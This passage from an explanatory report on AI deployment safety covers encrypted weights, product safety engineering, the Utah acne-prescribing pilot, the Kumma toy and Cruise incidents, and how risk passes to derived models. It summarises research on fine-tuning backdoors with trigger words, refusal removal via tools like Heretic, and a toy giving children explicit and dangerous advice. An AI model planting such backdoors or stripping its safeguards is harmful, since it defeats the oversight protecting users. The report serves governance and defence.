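4. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the bank has removed the filter, the fingerprint is wrong and the server refuses to send the decryption key.
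5. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the protected area, where the software decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

Ordinary signing protects the customer from a package that someone else has altered. This arrangement also protects the developer from the customer, which gives the developer back some of the control that a host has.

| Control on a hosted endpoint | With encrypted weights at the customer's site |
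|---|---|
| Keeping the weights from the user | Restored, as long as the hardware protection holds |
| Filters the user can't remove | Restored, if they run inside the protected area |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Restored for these weights |
| Rate limits | Restored, if a restart doesn't reset the count |
| Withdrawal | Partly restored: the developer can refuse the next key |
| Immediate updates | Partly restored: the developer can refuse keys to old versions, but the customer has to install the new one |
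| Logs the supplier can search for misuse | Not restored, unless the customer agrees to send them |

How quickly a developer can withdraw a model depends on how long each key lasts. If the software needs a new key every week, the developer can stop the model within a week. A site with no internet connection can't fetch keys, so the developer would have to issue one that lasts for months, which makes withdrawal slower.

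The missing logs are a bigger loss, because an employee of the bank could try hundreds of jailbreaks against the filter without the developer noticing. The bank would have to watch for this itself. It could also save the model's answers and use them to train an imperfect copy.

The hardware is also in the bank's building. A hosted model's weights are protected by the host's physical security as well as its software, but the protection on the bank's copy has to withstand someone who can open the machine and work on it for months. That may be a reasonable risk with a regulated bank that has signed a contract, but it would be much less reasonable to sell the same package to anonymous buyers and treat it as equivalent to a hosted endpoint.

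## Controls and incidents in complete and embedded systems

A bank that runs Alder on its own servers may use it for almost anything, so Alder's developer has to guess which hazards to test for. The maker of a home robot has less to guess because it chose the arm, the cameras and the chores. It can also add controls that don't involve language, such as a motor too weak to break a finger.

### Where the product is meant to work

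The home robot's operational design domain, the conditions under which it should work safely, might be limited to objects under 2 kg and indoor rooms with level floors and no children under five present. Simkin and colleagues include the people the product affects in the domain and, for models that work from images, ask for a description of how the surroundings look. They also ask engineers to identify any condition that affects the model's predictions but can't be measured or labelled, because tests can't cover it properly.

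Engineers use the domain to decide what to test. Suppose the robot's makers distinguish 3 levels of light, 4 kinds of floor and 5 arrangements of people and pets, which makes 60 combinations. They run 20 trials of each, 1,200 in all, without a failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate across an even mix of these conditions is below about 0.25%. But for one combination, such as dim light, a rug and a dog, 20 clean trials only rule out failure rates above about 14%, which is the figure a family with a dog and a dark hallway needs.

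A stated domain reduces risk only if something keeps the product inside it. A car can check its position on a map and disable self-driving outside the approved area. The robot can measure the load on its arm, but it may not be able to tell a four-year-old from a six-year-old, so the maker may have to rely on a warning in the manual. NVIDIA lowers a product's risk category for a technical restriction on use but not for ordinary safeguards, so a car's perception software stays in category 3 even with perfect perception and backup systems.

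### The V-model

Engineers then list the ways the product could hurt someone. NVIDIA's teams start from a collection of known hazards that the company built from incident databases, market data and consultation. Simkin and colleagues consider this approach suitable for a product with defined abilities and a known use. Assessing a frontier model also requires considering speculative risks that may not be present.

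For the home robot, with invented figures, the V-model's pairs of design decisions and tests might look like this:

| Design stage | Decision | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fetch light objects for adults at home | Trials in real homes |
| Safety requirements | The arm never presses on a person with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg | Press the arm against a force gauge |
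| Arrangement of parts | A touch sensor cuts the arm's power without going through Alder | Send the arm a dangerous plan and check that the sensor stops it |
| Individual parts | Alder's plans use only 30 permitted actions | Give Alder thousands of requests and count the plans that break the rule |

NVIDIA's engineers make the decisions from the top row down and run the tests from the bottom row up. They go through the process several times as a product matures. They also repeat the risk assessment if a component changes significantly, the operating conditions change, or a hazard proves severe or frequent.

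The touch sensor is especially useful in a product built on a language model. Nobody can test every sentence that a person might say to Alder, but the maker can test whether the sensor cuts the power, whatever Alder has planned. A speed limit has the same advantage. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so a 4 kg arm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.5 joules at half that speed. The limit caps this energy whether the plan is sensible, faulty or written by an attacker, unless the attacker can also change the limit.

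As with filters, extra sensors help most if they fail on different occasions. Two cameras may both miss a glass door, but a touch sensor will at least detect the collision. A stop button is a poor substitute for either kind of sensor because it depends on someone being nearby, paying attention and reacting in time.

### Devices that carry the weights and devices that call a host

The robot maker also has to decide where Alder runs.

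| | Weights on the device | Hosted endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | The model keeps working | The product loses whatever the model did |
| Updates | The maker sends them, and a device that stays offline keeps the old version | The host can change the model for every device at once |
| Cutting off service | The maker can disable only devices that connect | The host or the maker can stop the model for every device |

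The acceptable delay often determines whether software runs in the device or on a server. A car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres while it waits 0.2 seconds for a server to reply, so its braking software has to run in the car. A robot can wait a few seconds for a plan to tidy the kitchen, so its maker can leave Alder on a server as long as the robot's touch sensor and speed limit work without a connection.

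The maker also has to decide what the product does when the connection drops. A talking toy can go quiet, but a robot holding a pan of hot soup shouldn't let go of it, and a car shouldn't stop in the fast lane.

If the host of an endpoint replaces Alder, the maker's old results can become obsolete, because they came from tests on a different model. The maker can ask for a version that doesn't change, but the host will probably retire it eventually. A robot with its own copy of Alder keeps the version that the maker tested, including its faults, until an update arrives.

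Releasing updates in stages catches some new faults before they reach every device. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error once in 2,000 robot-days, and 1,000 robots receive it a week before the other 99,000. The maker should expect 3.5 errors that week, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. If the error occurs once in 100,000 robot-days, the chance falls to about 7%, and the fault will probably go out to the whole fleet.

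### Rules for cars, medical devices and other products

Carmakers and medical-device companies used most of these methods before language models existed, and their standards bodies and regulators are adapting them to AI. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian in fog. Neural networks often fail in this second way.

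ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on safety requirements for AI, on training and test data, and on monitoring cars after sale. The carmaker combines the evidence into a structured argument that the AI is safe enough. Carmakers have to follow the specification only if regulators or customers insist on it, because it is not a law.

Some makers of medical software want to retrain it often, but a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress authorized the FDA in 2022 to approve changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks.

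A company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might, for example, get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version without another review, provided that the new version still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. This would be hard to arrange for a device that relies on someone else's endpoint, because the manufacturer can't promise to test each new model before release unless the host agrees to keep the old one running.

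The EU AI Act's high-risk duties include risk management, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. They were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. For these products, the duties apply only if an outside body has to assess the product and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Cars follow their own approval rules. Until these dates, makers still have to comply with the older product laws.

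### An AI that can prescribe only acne treatments

A product without moving parts can also benefit from a narrow purpose. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. A patient proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The process takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

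The software can select only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three of them, tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all for use on the skin. The state forbids the AI to prescribe pills or hormones. Fixed rules either block patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

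These limits cap the harm from a bad prescription far more reliably than an instruction to be careful. They don't prevent a missed diagnosis when a patient has something other than acne. Some of the rules also depend on patients knowing and honestly reporting the answers, because a face scan can't detect a pregnancy.

Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds. ABC News gives these stages from the company's announcement:

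| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor |

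The state's office also describes monthly samples of at least 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), and after 500 patients without one it could be as high as 0.6%. The true rate for acne creams is presumably much lower because the creams carry little risk, but these results wouldn't show that. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also go along with its mistake, so agreement doesn't show that the AI is right.

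The monthly sample is the weakest check. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong and nobody complains, a 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time.

If something serious happens, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review everything. The state can end the pilot at any time, and every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Nolla's written proposal sets out its methods and safety measures, and all parties must sign any amendment. Whether replacing the underlying model would count as an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the model.

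Utah has already tightened a similar pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is a sensible correction, because 250 trouble-free renewals of one kind of drug are little evidence that the AI will handle another kind safely. The state's medical board has also raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised.

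Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch. Utah's office replies in general terms that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority, which doesn't answer her question.

### The teddy bear that ran on several models

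Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, also had a clear purpose and group of users, but unlike Nolla's app, it could say almost anything.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of AI toys on 13 November 2025. When running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the teddy bear Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked which would be the most fun to explore. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* (Landymore) reports that, when running on a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's finding that the toys' guardrails varied and could "break down entirely".

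The testers were adults who kept pressing the bear to respond. They accepted that children were unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as an adult would, but were surprised that the bear kept introducing explicit topics itself (CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025)). The tests therefore show what the bear could say more clearly than how often a child would hear it, though being able to say such things is a serious enough problem in a toy.

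OpenAI quickly cut off the developer's access. On 14 November PIRG reported that OpenAI had told it the developer was suspended. OpenAI later confirmed this to the press, as The New York Times reported in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. FoloToy took the bear off sale for a safety audit.

But OpenAI could withdraw only its own models. FoloToy let customers choose which AI model powered the bear, and the advice about knives and matches had come from a Mistral model. Only FoloToy could have stopped every version of the toy at once. It could also have restricted the bear to a fixed set of songs and stories, as Nolla's app is restricted to a list of treatments, but that would have made the toy much less impressive.

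FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, after what it called a full week of testing and reinforcement. Its website then offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, though OpenAI did not answer Landymore's question about whether it had restored access. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. Both accounts may be right, since the bear could use several models, and losing one supplier is little threat to a toymaker that can switch to another in a week.

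OpenAI says it monitors how developers use its models and enforces its rules, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. In this case, it acted a day after outsiders published their findings. A host may not know that a toy uses its models. When testers raised similar concerns about a toy from another company, Alilo, in December 2025, OpenAI said it was investigating whether Alilo's traffic was coming through its API (Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). PIRG later concluded that leading AI companies do little to police the developers who pay for their models, as Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

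### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and described this sequence in findings published in January 2024.

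Pulling over was a safety measure, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. The car was on the kind of city street it was supposed to handle, so a tighter operational design domain would not obviously have helped. The accident points to a weakness of the V-model. Engineers test against the requirements somebody thought to write, so a pull-over function can pass every test if no requirement covers a person under the car.

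Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The US road-safety regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

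Cruise was in a much better position to act than OpenAI or FoloToy. It wrote the driving software, operated the whole fleet and had video of the crash, so it could have taken every car off the road that night without asking a supplier or owner. Doing so took more than three weeks because managers kept the cars running and regulators didn't have all the facts.

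## How risk passes to derived models and products

Cruise ran its own software on its own cars, but most AI products depend on a longer chain of developers and suppliers. A home robot might use a version of Alder that one company fine-tuned for household advice, a hobbyist then compressed, and a supplier put in a container for the robot's manufacturer.

Suppose Alder has picked up from its training data the false idea that a certain bleach spray and descaler are safe to mix. In a chat window this produces a bad answer, but in the robot it may produce a plan to pour both into one bucket. Nobody further down the chain added the danger, and Alder's developer may never hear of the robot.

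A derived model can also be riskier than its parent because fine-tuning accidentally weakened the safeguards, or because someone deliberately removed them and shared the result. The weights may also be passed on without the information about their limits and permitted uses.

### Inherited flaws

A plain copy of Alder keeps the bleach error, and a compressed copy almost certainly does too. Fine-tuning is less predictable. If the household-advice company trains on correct information about cleaning products, the error may disappear, but if its data doesn't cover the subject, the error will probably stay.

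The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that flaws in a few widely used base models can cause many applications to fail together. This also weakens the common check of asking a second product. If both products descend from Alder, their agreement about the bleach is very weak evidence that they are right.

Families of derived models can be large. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,142,823 public model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then traced 1,916 original models whose licences restricted their use. Within ten steps of derivation, these models had 133,812 descendants, an average of about 70 each.

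A company that tests a model before building on it can miss some inherited flaws, such as a backdoor that only certain words trigger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to answer harmful requests that included three chosen words and to refuse those that didn't. On 330 harmful requests without those words, the model gave a seriously harmful answer 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the words added, the rate was 63.3%.

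### Safeguards lost by accident

The same team also fine-tuned models on harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, a downloadable model, rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 did not lower it further.

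Those models are old, but later experiments have found the same problem. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained small chat models on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. The models clearly refused 42.6% of hostile prompts on average before training, but only a single-digit percentage afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* used harmless data in nine languages, and in some settings the models complied with unsafe prompts four times as often as before. The result depended on both the training language and the test language, so a developer who tests only in English could miss the problem.

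Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large changes in both directions. Models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

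Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that third parties had published on Hugging Face. Across eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the safety score was on average 4.9 points lower than the original's. One of the eight is the raw model from before Meta's safety training, so it isn't a derivative, and it scored 17.5 points lower. Without it the average loss is 3.1 points, and without the next worst model as well it is about 1.3. Another of the eight scored 6.2 points higher than the original. A version whose maker had deliberately suppressed its refusals lost 1.9 points, which casts some doubt on how well the score detects lost refusals. Four relatives of a Qwen model showed no average loss of safety.

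This unpredictability is a stronger reason to retest every derivative than the average loss of safety. A developer can't tell from the parent model's results, or from the fact that the new data is harmless, whether a particular model has become more or less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers don't realise that they are releasing a less safe model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that nobody is required to evaluate a derivative before people use it. Under the EU's one-third rule, ordinary fine-tuners don't have the duties of a model provider.

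### Safeguards removed on purpose

The tampering experiments showed that a skilled person can remove a model's refusals with few resources. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need that skill, because they can download one.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs, counted models on Hugging Face whose names and descriptions indicated that their makers had removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the models and nobody checked a sample by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598.

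A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some unsafe requests. According to 10a Labs, a 2025 study by Sokhansanj found that these models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Average production rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later output. Other methods produced the remaining 155 or so a month, well above the earlier average.

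Takedowns have a limited effect on this supply. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies under other people's accounts, and those copies would remain if the originals were deleted. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 models. 10a Labs considers repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, but compressing a model takes little skill, so other people could probably replace a large account fairly quickly.

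Convenience seems to affect what people build more than the number of models available does. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. One family of models, Dolphin, accounted for 30% of the projects, largely because Ollama users can install it with one command. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed.

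Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Lost limits and permitted uses

A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original model's abilities, but its author has to copy the licence terms across, and many don't.

Xu and colleagues measured how often restrictions on use, such as a ban on surveillance or malware, remained visible in a descendant's public licence information. A program searched the licence texts for prohibitions. On a sample of 200 texts, 96% of those it flagged did contain restrictions, and it caught 91% of those that did. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps:

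share remaining ≈ 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

On this curve, 59% of direct derivatives still show the restriction, as do 35% of models at the second step and 20% at the third.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the public record was sufficient to establish which terms apply to a model. They define the "governance horizon" as the point where it is sufficient for fewer than 20% of models, and they put it at seven steps. That figure understates the problem, because the record was sufficient for only 38% of models after a single step, and most derivatives are within the first few steps. However, the test is strict: a model with a clear licence of its own still fails if an ancestor's licence is missing. The original terms may also remain legally binding after the evidence of them is gone.

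Licence restrictions can also be lost when one model is derived from another. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which bans uses such as sexual chatbots. When derivatives change that licence, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which traced 880,057 models, found that half of the models derived directly from Gemma had lost their licence information.

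A model's licence restrictions are rarely visible once it becomes part of an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of software projects kept the terms of AI-specific licences, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 4.2% did. Both figures probably overstate the loss, because a programmer can put an MIT licence on her own code and still expect users to obey the model's licence when they download the weights separately.

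Many popular models have no such restrictions to lose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of 500 leading models. For those, safety warnings matter more than legal terms. Xu and colleagues didn't count warnings, but a warning about Alder and bleach could be lost in the same way as a licence, because each new author would have to copy it.

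Licence restrictions survive somewhat better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues followed programs under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to stay open, through PyPI, Python's main package repository. Their score for how restrictive the licences were fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 instead of heading towards zero. They attribute this to the machine-readable list of components that each package carries.

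They also simulated what Hugging Face could do about missing licences. Having models inherit their parents' terms made no difference to the horizon unless the site fixed well over half of the gaps, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring a declaration from every author worked better, and fixing 75% of the gaps this way moved the horizon from 7 steps to about 20 on average. Part of that gain is artificial, though, because the simulation labelled models of unknown origin "restricted", which fills the gap in the record without establishing their actual terms.

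### What can travel with the weights

| Attached information | What the next user should learn from it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Test results, known weaknesses, training data | The next author can leave it out, and the old test results don't describe the new weights |
| Licence | Permitted and forbidden uses | The next author can replace it, and users can ignore it |
| Watermark | That an AI produced a text or image | A user can leave out the software that adds it, or train it out of the weights |
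| Signature | Who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Any fine-tuning or compression changes the file, so the signature no longer matches |
| Record of the parent model | Which warnings and fixes apply | The author has to name the parent |

Model cards often lack important information from the start. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found training data disclosed for 14%, information about bias for 18% and a specified licence for 32%. Licences and separate use policies can also contradict each other. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the Apache licence grants such broad rights that a developer can't coherently add a list of forbidden uses to it.

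Xu and colleagues want the record of a model's parents to depend less on each author's goodwill, so they suggest signed chains of licences, marks embedded in the weights, and a register of parent models that the sharing site enforces. A signed chain would help honest developers most, because anyone with something to hide could upload a model as if it were new. However, people who remove safeguards mostly don't hide the parent model. 10a Labs identified the base model for all but 6.3% of the entries it collected, presumably because users want to know what they are downloading.

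### Repairing a flaw

Suppose Alder's developer corrects the bleach error and publishes new weights. Users of the developer's own endpoint get the correction as soon as the developer switches versions. The household-advice company has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new Alder, the hobbyist has to compress the result again, the container supplier has to publish an update, and the robot maker has to test and install it.

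To put invented numbers on this, say that Alder has many derivatives, all equally used. If 30% of them adopt the fix, and half of the deployments of those then update, the share repaired is

0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The other 85% keep the error. For models two steps from Alder, with 30% adoption at each step, the share without the error is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 4.5%.

Even 30% may be optimistic. *When Models Meet Users* summarises research which found that maintainers of models on Hugging Face shift from changing the weights to changing the documentation and settings as the models age.

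A patch that works directly on derivatives would avoid some of the waiting. Han and Takahashi built one to restore refusals that derivatives have lost. They compare a base model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt, extract a pattern linked to safe behaviour, and build a small adapter that strengthens it. The adapter fits any model fine-tuned from that base, with no further training. On the eight Llama relatives, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, and hardly affected general knowledge or needless refusals. On the Qwen models, safety also improved, but one or the other worsened more noticeably.

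If product makers could attach such a patch themselves, half of all deployments in the example might get it instead of 15%. But they would first have to know that their model descends from Alder, which is the kind of information that goes missing. The adapter strengthens refusals but doesn't correct facts, so it wouldn't help with the bleach problem. It also wouldn't help with models whose owners removed the safeguards on purpose, since those owners have no reason to install it.

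Hosts can withdraw a customer's fine-tuned model as well as their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* treats this as a major advantage over downloadable models, but the host has to notice the problem first. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues uploaded 100 openly harmful training examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its checks flagged none of them.

A host's mistake, such as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, spreads as fast as a host's repair. If Alder's new weights fixed the bleach error but introduced a worse one, every user of the endpoint would get the worse one immediately, while 85% of the downstream deployments would avoid it because they are slow to update. Hosting is therefore a clear advantage when people notice a fault quickly, since the host can also reverse it quickly, but less of one when nobody detects the fault for months.

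### Monitoring after release

No one can fix the bleach error until someone discovers it. In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. It draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review, and it found the field fragmented, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. NIST (2026) lists basic questions as open, including how often to monitor, whether the level of risk should determine that frequency, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated and human checks.

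A long supply chain makes all of these harder, because nobody can see the whole chain. Alder's developer can't see what the robots do. The robot maker may hear that a customer fell ill after a cleaning job, but has no way of knowing that a chatbot company received a similar complaint last month. If both traced the problem to Alder and reported it, the pattern would be obvious. 10a Labs found much more information about how people use a model in application descriptions than on the model's own page, so an investigator would do better to start with the products and trace them back to the model.

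### Who is responsible for what

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, divides duties among developers, adapters, hosts and application builders. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, divides control in much the same way, among the organisation that creates the model, the site that distributes it, the team that fine-tunes it and the company that builds a product on it.

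In the robot example, that principle makes Alder's developer responsible for testing the original weights, publishing their known weaknesses and announcing corrections. The household-advice company should retest after fine-tuning, name Alder as the parent model and pass on its warnings and terms. The robot maker has to test the finished machine, since only it knows that the robot can physically act on a wrong answer. If an endpoint supplies the model, its host should watch for misuse and warn customers before replacing the version they tested.

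The party able to fix a product may not know about a flaw that others have found but can't fix in that product. The robot maker controls the robot, but it can't tell that the developer's correction applies if the container's label doesn't mention Alder. A hobbyist who compressed one model and lost interest still controls the compressed version but doesn't maintain it.

Sharing sites could close part of this gap. Xu and colleagues recovered more than a million parent links from public information, so Hugging Face could presumably use the same links to send a safety notice to the publisher of every known descendant of Alder. The notice still wouldn't reach the robot's owner unless the manufacturer had recorded which model the robot contains.

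## Whether downloadable weights need a stricter release threshold

Few copies of a downloaded model receive a fix, so a developer's best chance to limit harm comes before it publishes the weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some models might enable serious misuse if anyone can download them, even with safeguards, while others might pose major risks in any form. The dispute over release thresholds mostly concerns models that a company could reasonably host but perhaps shouldn't publish.

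### The case for acting sooner

Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.ai make the most detailed case for a stricter threshold in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Z.ai publishes such models, so it is arguing for limits on its own releases, though it also has an interest in limits it can meet.

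A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published. A public download also reaches every kind of user at once, without the host's controls. Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that the same measured capability should trigger action sooner if the developer plans to publish the weights.

How much sooner depends on how well the hosted controls work. As a rough model,

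expected attacks = people who try × share who get past the controls × chance that each then succeeds

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use Alder for a serious attack. Its hosted endpoint stops 95% of them, and each of the rest has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year. If the developer publishes the weights and nothing stops anyone, the expected number rises to 10. To keep it at 0.5, Alder would have to be less useful to attackers, so that each had a 0.05% chance of success, a twentieth of the original. If the endpoint stopped only half of the attackers, the expected number with hosting would be 5, and the limit for downloadable weights would need to be only twice as strict as the limit for hosting.

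### Four factors and three zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to weigh four factors together. One is the deployment environment, which covers where people use the model and who supervises them. An endpoint's host can enforce some conditions, but a downloaded model may be used in a hospital or a hobby project, under any country's rules.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. The Framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. Ordinary users can also download a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed. The largest models need so much hardware and expertise that, according to the Framework, well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk at the frontier.

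The enabling capability is what the model can do to make a particular harm possible. For an open-weight model, developers should measure the highest level of this capability that a well-resourced attacker could reach by fine-tuning the model.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. For example, if companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, a model with some knowledge of viruses is less of a threat. A file that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if such safeguards improve.

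Developers then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. In the green zone, they can publish the weights only if the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, they should release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted users, or host it while they evaluate a wider release. In the red zone, they suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, others have to respond, such as the sites that distribute it and the people who defend against it.

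The Framework doesn't cover the risk that people lose control of an AI, because Concordia AI and Z.ai found no substantial evidence that this risk is greater when a model's weights are published than when the model is hosted.

They also give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and they accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that wants to publish could probably justify a green rating for most models.

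Developers also have to avoid counting the lost safeguards twice, once by testing the model without them and again by setting a lower limit for downloads. Suppose a model called Alder scores 10 out of 100 on a test of dangerous skills behind its endpoint's filters, 30 as a file that still refuses some requests, and 70 after hostile fine-tuning. If the developer sets a single limit of 50 on what an attacker can get in practice, the endpoint passes and the download fails, without a separate limit for downloads. Meta's policy works roughly like this. A developer that tests only the file as released would get a score of 30 and need a lower limit to make up for the missing fine-tuning test. Even with worst-case testing, some extra margin makes sense, because someone may find a better attack after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

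### Comparing a release with what already exists

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be judged by their marginal risk. On this view, an assessor has to show that a criminal could do more harm with a published model than with the tools already available, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. If a novice can find the same instructions in a library, withholding the model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

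According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues identify five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. Most of these properties help honest users as well as criminals.

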